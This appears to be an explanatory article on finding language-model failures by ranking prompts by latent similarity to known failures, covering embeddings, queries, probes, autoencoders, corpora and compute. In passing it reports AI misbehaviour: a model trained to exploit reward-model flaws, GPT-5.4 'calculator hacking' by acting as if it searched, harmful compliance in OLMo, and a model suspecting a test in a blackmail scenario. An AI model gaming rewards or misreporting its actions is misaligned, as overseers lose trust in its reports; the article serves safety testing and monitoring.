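# Finding new failure-inducing inputs by their latent similarity to known failures

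## What the search does and how its success is measured

Latent-similarity search is a way to find inputs on which an AI model fails. It starts from known failures, searches a large collection of other inputs for those the model represents similarly, and tests those first. "Latent" refers to the representation, a long list of numbers that stands for a text inside the model and is hidden from readers.

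A developer might know of five prompts that led its language model to give dangerous instructions. The developer also has a log of a million user prompts, with answers that nobody has checked, and can run and check only a thousand of them. If one prompt in ten thousand causes this sort of failure, a random sample of a thousand will most likely contain no such prompts. So the developer ranks the million prompts by their similarity to the five and checks the top thousand.

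The search works only if inputs that a model represents similarly tend to cause similar failures. This is an empirical claim that may hold for some models and kinds of failure but not for others.

### The five steps

1. Collect seeds. A seed is a known failure of the target model, which is the model under test. A failure is an output that breaks a stated rule, such as a false statement or compliance with a harmful request, so somebody has to state the rule first.
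2. Turn the seeds and the corpus into vectors (ordered lists of numbers). The corpus is the fixed collection of texts to search, here the million prompts.
3. Rank the corpus by closeness to the seeds. With several seeds, the developer can average their vectors, compare each text with each seed, or train a small classifier.
4. Run the target model on the top-ranked texts and have a judge, either a person or another model, decide which outputs are failures. A text on which the target model fails is a trigger.
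5. Add the confirmed failures to the seeds and search again.

The ranking only identifies prompts that might cause failures, and testing a prompt with a few answers can miss a failure. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a failure the next time. If a prompt fails with probability p per answer, the chance that N answers contain no failures is (1 − p)^N. For a prompt that fails once in a hundred answers, that chance is 95% with five answers and still 22% with 150. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Five answers per prompt exposed 771 triggers. A separate run with 150 answers per prompt exposed 1,554, although the overall share of unsafe answers was nearly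 the same (7.50% against 7.54%).

### Activations, embeddings and cosine similarity

The vectors can come from two places. The first is the target model itself. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. To get one vector for a whole prompt, researchers often take the last token's, because it can contain information from all the tokens before it. For example, *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token's vector at layer 21 of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives 3,584 numbers per prompt. The model does not have to write an answer or run its remaining layers to produce this vector.

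The other source is an external embedding, a vector from a separate text encoder trained to place texts of similar meaning near each other. Broadwater and Broadwater used one from OpenAI with 1,024 numbers per prompt. An external embedding works for any target model, including one available only through a paid interface. But a prompt gets the same vector whichever model is being tested. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Router* that two prompts with similar meanings can expose a weakness specific to one model that nobody could detect from the text.

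Texts that look unrelated to a reader can also have similar activations. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gives an example with two models from 2024. Out of 2,048 texts, the ten closest to a given web page in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B seem at first glance to have little in common with it. Yet seven of the ten were also among the closest in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from a different company. The texts do have something in common, but it need not be related to failure.

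Closeness usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. Vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling either vector doesn't change the score, which depends only on direction. A nearest-neighbour search finds the items whose vectors are closest to a query vector by this measure or a similar one.

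### Older versions of the search

Document retrieval has had such a loop since the mid-1960s, under the name relevance feedback. A user marks the first results as relevant or not, and the system uses Rocchio's formula to move the query's vector toward the relevant documents and away from the others. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, give the example of a query that weights the words "retrieval" and "information" at (0.7, 0.3). After the user approves a document at (0.2, 0.8), the new query is halfway between the two, at (0.45, 0.55). Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, searched 10 billion images for rare concepts by considering only the neighbours of examples they had already labelled. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models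 using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, looked up the neighbours of images that a classifier got wrong, taking the ten nearest training images by cosine similarity in the classifier's second-to-last layer. For a mushroom that the classifier had labelled a snail, all ten were snails photographed, like the mushroom, against human skin and grass. They used these neighbours to explain the error, which they had found by generating images from captions. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, applied the whole loop to failures. Their tool, AdaVision, uses an external encoder to fetch images that resemble the failures a user has just confirmed from a collection of five billion. Its users found close to twice as many failures as with a version that lacked this feature and a few other aids.

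### How far the premise holds

The search assumes that inputs with similar vectors fail in similar ways. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) gives the usual reasoning for simple feedforward networks: two inputs that switch the same neurons on and off probably pass through the same part of the network's logic. For large language models, this is an intuition that needs testing.

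Much of the testing so far comes from work on routing, which means choosing which of several language models should answer a prompt. A router has to predict whether a model will answer correctly, and the simplest routers do this from the model's record on the nearest prompts. The failures in this work are mostly wrong answers to exam and coding questions, so the results apply to unsafe behaviour only by analogy.

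*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) defines the premise as "locality". If two prompts lie closer together than some distance δ, a model's scores on them differ by less than a bound ε(δ), which is zero at distance zero. With external embeddings, the further apart two prompts were, the less a set of models agreed in how they fared on them, with a correlation of −0.815 on science questions and −0.875 on school mathematics. These figures probably overstate the support for the premise, because the analysis first sorted the pairs of prompts into bins by distance, which hides the scatter among individual pairs. Still, in *The Routing Plateau* (2026), trained routers improved on plain neighbour lookup by at most 0.006 in a measure of how well each ranked the models for a given prompt.

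Torti and colleagues found that, with external embeddings, 95.5% of a prompt's hundred nearest neighbours came from the same source benchmark as the prompt in one collection, and 97.3% in another, so neighbour lookup mostly recognised the type of task. When they removed the prompt's own benchmark from the record, choosing a model by neighbour lookup scored 0.6615 (right answers minus a charge for cost), no better than the 0.6618 for always picking the single best model. The same lookup rule scored 0.7007 on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A rule that ignored the nearest prompts and instead blended the models' average records on all the other benchmarks, with weights from a trained classifier, scored 0.7006 on the same external embeddings, so they still held usable information. The result is still a problem for finding failures, because the triggers most worth finding are of types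 not yet among the seeds, and plain closeness in the external embedding gave no help with new types of task.

Varshney and colleagues also found activations more informative than an external embedding. They measured AUC, the probability that a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For a group of leading models, a network trained on activations reached 0.856, and neighbour lookup in the external embedding reached 0.789. Training explains part of that gap, since a network trained on the external embedding reached 0.804. In both comparisons, the activations came from a separate open model, not from the models whose answers were being predicted. The results show that activations hold useful information about failure, but not that a search using the target model's own activations works.

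Similarity in the target model's own activations may also be an unreliable sign of failure. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions without changing the task and recorded how far each rewording moved the internal state of the model answering them. Even a large shift could leave the answer correct. In one experiment with Qwen3-32B, they also put the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order and none in all four. The model could therefore fail on one prompt and pass on another that differed only in the order of its options.

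### Precision, lift and recall

The developer can check whether the premise holds well enough to be useful by counting triggers. Suppose 100 of the developer's million prompts are triggers. The base rate, the share of prompts in the corpus that are triggers, is then 0.01%. The developer tests the top 1,000 prompts and finds 40 triggers.

Precision is the share of tested candidates that are triggers, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, here 4% over 0.01%, or 400. A thousand random tests would have found 0.1 triggers on average, so even 4% precision is 400 times better than chance. Recall is the share of all triggers in the corpus that the search finds, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. It equals lift times the fraction of the corpus tested (400 × 0.001 = 0.4).

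Measured lifts can be far smaller. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts that had produced no failure in five answers by their average cosine similarity, in the external embedding, to the five most similar prompts that had failed. They then counted how many of the top tenth failed in the longer run. The table compares their two models with the invented example. The models' precision and recall are calculated from the published lifts and counts.

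| | Invented example | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to search | 1,000,000 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Triggers among them | 100 | 790 | 214 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share tested | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 4% | 38.5% | 6.4% |
| Lift | 400 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Recall | 40% | 24% | 17% |

Precision cannot exceed 100%, so at a base rate of 16.0% no method could reach a lift above about 6. A lift of 2.40 is therefore less weak than it looks next to 400. A very large lift is possible only when failures are very rare. Wiles and colleagues report a ratio of the same kind: their classifier mistook flies for bees in 0.0014% of generated pictures of flies and in 0.72% of those with the fly on a flower, a 497-fold increase. Even so, it avoided that mistake in more than 99% of the flower pictures.

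Recall is the hardest of these numbers to obtain because it requires knowing how many triggers the search missed. Broadwater and Broadwater could estimate it because they ran every prompt 150 times, which produced about 854,000 answers per model. A developer who has a million prompts but can test only a thousand would not know how many triggers the search missed.

Judges also make mistakes, which distort the measured lift more when failures are rare. Suppose the judge in the invented example catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. Among the top 1,000 it reports about 50 failures, 40 of them real. Among 1,000 random prompts it reports about 10, nearly all false. The apparent lift falls from 400 to about 5, though the search has not changed. The 1% rate is also a generous assumption. In Broadwater and Broadwater, one of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing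 the automated judge's labels. The two agreed on 80.0% of the answers, and about a fifth of the judge's reported failures were not failures by the human rating.

### Forty copies or ten families

None of these measures shows whether the 40 triggers differ from one another. If all 40 are the same request with a few words changed, they reveal one fault, which the developer probably already knew about from the seed. If they fall into ten failure families (groups with a common cause or technique), the developer has ten faults to repair, and each repair may also stop triggers that nobody has found. *ProbeLLM* (2026) makes the same distinction between a failure case, which is a single input with a wrong output, and a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern with a shared cause.

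Similarity search is especially prone to this problem, because the nearest thing to a seed is a copy of the seed. Salton and Buckley dealt with a version of it in document retrieval, where a revised query moves documents the user has already approved to the top of the list, raising the scores without helping the user. Before scoring the new search, they removed every document the user had already seen. Gao and colleagues filter out duplicate images for a similar reason. Broadwater and Broadwater went further and excluded prompts with the same underlying intent from the scoring set, so their lifts do not come from rewordings of a single request.

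A search can also have a good hit rate without adding a family to the list. Hu and colleagues ranked new rewordings by a risk score that was computed partly from activations and didn't use nearest neighbours. The rewordings they finally picked failed 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those the score had marked as low-risk. Before looking at any answers, they had also sorted the rewordings by the kind of change each made, but they found no new type that they could state as a rule and reuse.

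### Monitoring and tracing

A monitor that checks live traffic can use much the same vectors, but it has to decide about every exchange, often fast enough to block an answer. In the invented example, the developer tested 24 harmless prompts for every trigger. That ratio is acceptable for a search, because each wrong guess adds only one test. A monitor that blocked 24 harmless users for each harmful one would be unusable. However, the search leaves most of the corpus untested, and a low rank is not evidence that a prompt is safe.

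Tracing a behaviour to its training data means working backwards from a known failure to the training examples that produced it. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* ranks training examples by how many neurons they switch on or off in the same way as a given input, to guide the search for labels whose change would alter the prediction. Similarity can suggest such examples, but the direct test of whether they caused the failure is to change the data and retrain the model. A training example close to a failure also need not be a trigger. For example, the snail photographs that Wiles and colleagues found close to their mushroom were correctly labelled.

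## Turning known failures into a search query

The developer with five failing prompts and a log of a million others has to turn these five seeds into a query, the vector that the search compares with every text in the log. The developer must choose which model supplies the vectors, which text to give it, which layer and tokens to use, and how to combine the seeds. A poor choice can produce a query that finds prompts with the same subject or length as the seeds but few new prompts that trigger the failure.

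### Activations or an external embedding

Only the target model's own activations can reflect how that model processes a prompt, but they take more work to obtain than an external embedding. The developer needs access to the model's weights, has to run the model over the whole log, and may have to repeat the run after each round of training. With an external encoder, the developer can embed the log once and reuse the embeddings for every model under test.

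An earlier version of the target model can also supply the vectors. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a failure that appeared in the open model OLMo 2 7B during a late stage of training, in which the model learned from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Before that stage, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with many of them if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire took its vectors from the earlier version, which did not have the failure, and could still use them to find training examples that contributed to it.

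### Prompt, response or both

Computing a prompt's vector doesn't require generating an answer, so ranking prompts takes little compute. But the vector is the same whether the answer turns out well or badly, so if a prompt fails once in a hundred answers, its vector can at best reflect that 1% chance.

Vectors from the response reflect what the model did. The developer's log already contains answers, so the model only has to process them. Without logged answers, the developer would have to generate one for every prompt in the corpus, which is much of the computation the search was meant to avoid. Searching with response vectors also tends to find failures that have already happened rather than prompts that might fail next time.

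A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on a response also contain information about the prompt. With an external encoder, the developer has to join the prompt and response before encoding them to capture both. In either case, the developer needs to represent the seeds and the corpus the same way, since a prompt's vector may differ from a response's simply because one is a question and the other an answer.

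### Which layer

Intermediate layers often give better vectors than the last layer, which is the obvious choice. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the model's training task, which for most language models is predicting the next token. Some of the gain may be luck, since the best of many layers will tend to beat any one layer chosen in advance. The tasks also measured how well the vectors captured general properties of texts, not whether a model would fail on them.

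The best layer for a query may depend on what the developer wants the matches to have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The model developed many odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. When a tool translated activations from a layer just before the midpoint into text, the text often mentioned the supposed flaws. Text from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the flaws. If other failures follow this pattern, a query from the earlier layer might find different failures with the same cause, while one from the later layer might find only more examples of the same habit.

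Goodfire chose its layer by adding the query vector to the model's activations at layers 16 to 26 and looking for where this caused the most harmful compliance. Layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect, and Goodfire used layer 20. But a good layer for changing behaviour may not be the best layer for searching. The developer could instead hide some seeds among prompts that did not fail, search with the remaining seeds, and keep the layer at which the hidden seeds rank highest. With only five seeds, the result would be very noisy.

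### Which token, or an average

The search needs one vector per text, often the vector of the last token. In a chat model, the last token before the answer is usually a marker that opens the assistant's turn. This marker is the same for every prompt, so differences in its vector come from the preceding text. In the Claude Haiku experiment, the mentions of reward-model flaws appeared most often at this marker.

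Averaging over all tokens makes the vector less dependent on how a text ends, but it dilutes the effect of any short passage. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt cause the failure, they supply 1% of the average. A single unusually long vector could also dominate the average, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw rare vectors in the open model Gemma-3-27B that were much longer than the rest. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging prevents this.

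Taking the maximum of each entry over all tokens preserves a signal that appears on only a few tokens, but it also tends to give longer texts higher values. If an entry is high by mistake on one token in a thousand, about 5% of 50-token texts will contain such a token, compared with 86% of 2,000-token texts.

Sampling a few tokens can miss the signal. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. In a blackmail scenario, this found fewer suspicious responses than reading what the model had written. Even translations from tokens next to an openly stated suspicion showed no sign of it.

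### Subtracting the corpus average

Before comparing activations, the developer usually needs to centre them by subtracting the corpus's average vector from each one. Otherwise, unrelated texts can look almost identical. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier findings that the vectors in deeper layers lie in a narrow cone, all pointing in roughly the same direction.

If two texts have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, because both have the same large first entry. If the corpus average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1 because the texts differ from the average in opposite directions.

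Centring can also change the order of the results. Suppose the seed is (10, 2) and the corpus contains the texts (10, 6) and (10, −1). Without centring, the seed's cosine is 0.94 with (10, 6) and 0.96 with (10, −1), so the search ranks the wrong text first. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), turns the seed into (0, 2), and the scores become 1 and −1. Without centring, the large shared entry makes the cosine behave like a distance measure, which favours texts near the average over strong examples of whatever sets the seed apart.

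The average subtracted from the seeds has to come from the corpus or a large sample of it. Subtracting the seeds' own average would leave vectors that average to zero, so they could not be averaged into a query.

### Four queries

Let h(x) be the centred vector of text x. The seeds are s₁ to sₙ, and g₁ to gₘ are similar inputs on which the model did not fail. The four common queries are:

1. A single seed: q = h(s₁)
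2. The mean of several seeds: q = (1/n) Σ h(sᵢ)
3. The mean over failures minus the mean over matched non-failures: q = (1/n) Σ h(sᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(gⱼ)
4. The weights of a logistic-regression probe: q = w, where the probe estimates the probability of failure as p(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h(x) + b))

A single seed is enough to start a search, but its vector reflects everything about the seed, including its wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) identify wording as a source of superficial matches in searches of training data.

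The mean of several seeds keeps what they share, while their differences partly cancel out. This works badly if the seeds belong to different failure families. The mean of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is closest to texts that are halfway between the two families and may belong to neither. The alternative is to score each text by its most similar seed:

score(x) = maxᵢ cos(h(x), h(sᵢ))

In one experiment, 20 models had written the training answers, and Goodfire used the scores to choose four of those models to exclude. Scoring by the closest of 150 examples led to a better choice than scoring by their average.

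The probe finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate failures from non-failures. It minimises

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ|w|²

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The search then ranks texts by w·h(x).

Unlike the difference of means, the probe accounts for how much each entry varies. Suppose failures and non-failures differ by 1 on average in each of two entries. Within each group, the first entry has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means weights them equally, at (1, 1). If the entries are independent and normally distributed, the ideal weights are the gap divided by the variance, or (0.01, 1), so the noisy first entry hardly counts.

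The probe needs many more examples to learn this. With 3,584 numbers per prompt and only forty labelled prompts, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on those forty prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe works, so the developer has to test it on others. Even a probe that passes this test may miss unfamiliar attacks. With five seeds, the difference of means is the safer choice, but a probe becomes a better option as the search confirms more failures.

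### Why subtract matched inputs

Centring removes what the seeds share with the whole corpus, but not what they share only with each other. If five failing questions are all about opera, a query built from their mean will find more questions about opera. Subtracting opera questions that did not fail removes the subject and leaves whatever distinguishes the failures.

Suppose the model invents facts when a question assumes something false. In a simplified case, the centred vectors have three entries, which measure opera, football and false assumptions. The failing opera questions average (8, 0, 3) and the matched opera questions average (8, 0, 0). Their difference is (0, 0, 3).

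| Text in the corpus | Vector | Cosine with the mean of the failures | Cosine with the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera question, no false assumption | (8, 0, 0) | 0.94 | 0 |
| Football question, false assumption | (0, 8, 3) | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Searching with the difference instead of the mean moves the football question, the likely trigger, into first place ahead of the harmless opera question. Subtracting also removes style if the two groups share it. Real activations don't have one labelled entry per property, but the argument still works if a false assumption shifts the vector in about the same direction whatever the subject.

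Goodfire matched its examples carefully. It took 8,000 harmful requests written by another model and generated answers to each from the versions of OLMo before and after the late training stage, with and without formatting instructions. It kept the 150 requests for which only the later version gave harmful answers, and only with the formatting instruction. For each request, it subtracted the vector for the earlier version's refusal from the vector for the later version's harmful answer. The request was the same in both, so its subject largely cancelled out. Goodfire then averaged the 150 differences.

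Adding this query vector to the earlier version's activations made it comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. The vector had almost no effect on the same requests without the instruction, which suggests that it represents this particular failure and not harmful compliance in general. But refusals and harmful answers also differ in tone and often in length, and the subtraction doesn't remove those differences from the vector.

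Matched inputs can be hard to obtain. The developer can edit a seed until the model stops failing, or use similar prompts that passed. But some prompts that passed can still trigger the failure, like those that Broadwater and Broadwater exposed only in their longer run. Subtracting such prompts removes part of the signal the developer wants to keep.

### Searching by features

A sparse autoencoder makes it possible to choose which properties count in a search. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

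a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to keep the rebuilt vector x̂ close to x and few entries of a active. Each entry of a is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs. A language model labels a feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that do not.

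*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. It represented each text by the highest value of each feature over all the text's tokens. Llama only processed texts that other models or people had written. These vectors would therefore be an external representation for a developer testing some other model, even though they come from Llama's activations.

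To search for failures, the developer could select the features that are active more often in the seeds than in matched non-failures. The score of a text x would then be a weighted sum of its values on those features:

score(x) = Σ cᵢvᵢ(x)

Here vᵢ(x) is the highest value of feature i in text x, and cᵢ is that feature's weight. Jiang and colleagues tested similar steps separately, but did not start from failing prompts. They compared how often features occurred in different sets of texts, and they retrieved texts using features whose labels matched a written description.

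Their results suggest that features can separate a property of a text from its subject. They tried to group 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by reasoning style. An external embedding grouped them by subject, such as money or distance, and so did an embedding model instructed to group by reasoning style. When they kept only the features related to reasoning, the groups reflected how the solutions were written. In a search for "model stuck in repetitive loop", external embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned a text that repeated itself.

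Jiang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on six collections of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 searches per collection. Features generally matched or beat external embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen, and did best on chat answers and other texts similar to the autoencoder's training data. Combining features with the strongest embedding method worked better than either alone.

This comparison comes closest to testing which vectors are better for finding triggers, but it measured only whether the texts had a given property. The routing comparisons by Torti and colleagues and by Varshney and colleagues did not use the target models' own activations. Goodfire compared its method with a language-model judge and a gradient-based method, but not with an external embedding. None of them ranked the same prompts by both the target model's own activations and an external embedding,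 then counted the triggers each ranking found. It is therefore unclear how much the target model's activations add.

Some concepts also lack a usable feature. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used came with labels for only 61,521 of its features, possibly because its maker had removed many of the harmful ones, which someone looking for dangerous requests may need. Other concepts can be missing because they were rare in the training data. In the Claude Haiku experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on general text, and it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reward-model flaws behind the habit.

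### Checking why two texts match

A developer can break down a high score to see what produced it. A cosine is a sum of products, and the largest products show which entries contribute most. This helps little with raw activations, because their entries have no labels. If the entries are features, the developer might find that two prompts match mainly because both contain numbered lists.

Labels can be wrong, and a feature that the failures share may not cause them. The direct test is to change that feature and run the target model again. Jiang and colleagues did this with a harmless quirk of Tülu 3, an open model. In its training data, prompts with features for mathematics and lists tended to have answers with a feature for "hope", because many answers ended with "I hope it is correct". They wrote new prompts that varied five suspected features. The model used the phrase for problems that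 had several parts and a character, sometimes even when the problem was about coding.

Natural language autoencoders, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude, describe an activation in ordinary text. One language model writes a description of the activation, and a second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The developer could use one to describe a seed and its match, then check whether the descriptions share anything besides the subject.

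These descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not those about the model's reasoning.

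An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a truthful description either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which a system whose training started from implausible descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The developer can treat a description as a source of hypotheses to test by editing the prompt.

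Natural language autoencoders also take too much compute to use on more than a small number of matches. They write about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing one activation from each of the million prompts would take about 500 million tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts in a layer with a single matrix. In early tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two previous versions.

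## Searching a large corpus and what it costs

A search can find only triggers that are in the corpus, however good the query is. The main choices of corpus are public chat logs, web text and a developer's own traffic.

### Chat logs, web text and private traffic

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They came to try out and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that such sessions contain many adversarial and explicit prompts. A moderation tool flagged 5% of the conversations, but Zheng and colleagues expect the true harmful share to be higher.

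The number of triggers in a log depends on the target model. The tool flagged user messages in 831 of Llama-2-13B-chat's conversations and the model's answers in 53. For Vicuna-33B, a model without safety training, the figures were 7,083 and 6,721. A developer therefore has to run the logged prompts through the current target model, because the logged answers only show how the old models failed.

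WildChat came from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. The largest version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, has 4,743,336 conversations and runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with traffic from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat over-represents heavy users. It also contains many prompts built from the same templates, for tasks such as translation, which people probably sent by script. The developer should remove near-copies before searching, because otherwise one template could fill the top thousand results.

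More recent conversations are available in *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 chats that people had shared publicly by September 2026. An automated judge flagged 6.15% of those it scored, most often for misinformation. People tend to share chats that are funny or outrageous, so this percentage is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

Old chats can expose failures in new models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models generate new responses to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting failure rates correlated at 0.65 with those in the models' real traffic. But for six kinds of failure linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is a poor place to look for those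 failures.

Web text collections are far larger than chat logs and cover many more subjects. FineWeb, a public collection from 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens. But most web pages are not requests, so the developer has to turn a page into a prompt, for example by writing a question about it, before testing the target model.

A developer's own traffic is the closest match to the inputs the model will receive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They tracked failures including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, or about 350 per million. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably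 be missing from a log of one million, in which case no ranking could find it.

### What privacy rules allow

The public logs have conditions on access and use. The full version of WildChat includes toxic conversations, and its maintainers give access only to people who explain in detail why they need them. Users of *sharetrawl* must agree to non-commercial use, not try to identify anyone, and delete any conversations the maintainers report as removed.

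Private traffic is also only partly available to the developer. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic, so a search of the same data would miss any failures specific to those uses.

Retention rules can also remove the most useful prompts. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), the company keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them. Otherwise, according to its *How long do you store my data*, it keeps them for up to 30 days, or up to two years if its safety systems flag them. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic use flagged chats for safety research even after a user opts out. For users who opt out, the unnoticed failures that a similarity search is meant to find are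 therefore deleted within 30 days, and the long-term archive contains mainly failures that a classifier has already caught.

### Computing and storing the vectors

To compute activations, the developer runs the target model over the whole corpus once. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of operations is roughly

2 × parameters × tokens

Running a 7-billion-parameter model over a billion tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would finish the run in roughly ten hours. Stopping at a layer halfway through the model would halve the time.

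A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8 KB. The table applies these figures to four corpora, with one vector per text. The first two rows use the LMSYS-Chat-1M averages of 69.5 tokens per prompt, 214.5 tokens per response and two exchanges per conversation. The last two rows assume passages of 500 tokens.

| Corpus | Texts | Tokens | Hours on one H100 | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
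| A million prompts | 1 million | 70 million | 0.7 | 8 GB |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, whole conversations | 1 million | 570 million | 6 | 8 GB |
| A sample of web passages | 100 million | 50 billion | 500 | 0.8 TB |
| FineWeb | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 150,000 | 250 TB |

Processing a chat log takes little compute, but processing FineWeb would occupy a thousand H100s for about six days. Keeping a vector for every token would increase the storage needed for LMSYS-Chat-1M from 8 GB to nearly 5 TB.

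### Exact search and three shortcuts

An exact search compares the query with every vector and keeps the highest scores. For a million prompts, this takes about four billion multiplications, which one H100 finishes in well under a second. For 100 million passages, the slow part is reading 0.8 TB of vectors, which takes almost three minutes from a disk that delivers 5 GB per second. The computer can score hundreds of queries while reading the vectors once. Since someone looking for failures can usually wait a few minutes, exact search is practical for most chat logs and even for moderately large samples of web text.

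Larger corpora, or searches that need instant answers, call for approximate methods. One method is to sort the vectors into inverted lists. A clustering algorithm divides 100 million vectors into, say, 10,000 groups and stores the centre of each. The search compares the query with the 10,000 centres, then with the vectors in the 50 nearest groups. If the groups are equal in size, that makes 510,000 comparisons instead of 100 million. The search misses any close match in a group it didn't search. SEA, a method for finding factual errors, also narrows its search in two stages, first to Wikipedia documents and then to paragraphs.

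A neighbour graph links each vector to a few dozen others near it. The search starts at one vector, moves to linked vectors that are closer to the query, and stops when it finds none closer. It may need only a few thousand comparisons, but it can stop at a vector that is closer to the query than its neighbours but not the closest in the corpus. It can also miss an unusual text that few others link to, which is a drawback when the triggers are unusual.

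Product quantisation reduces storage by compressing the vectors. It cuts each 4,096-number vector into 256 pieces of 16 numbers and replaces each piece with the closest of 256 standard pieces. Recording each replacement takes one byte, so the vector shrinks from 8,192 bytes to 256, and 100 million vectors fit into 26 GB. The scores become less precise, which can reorder texts with similar scores. Developers usually correct for this by ranking the top 10,000 results from the compressed search again with the original vectors.

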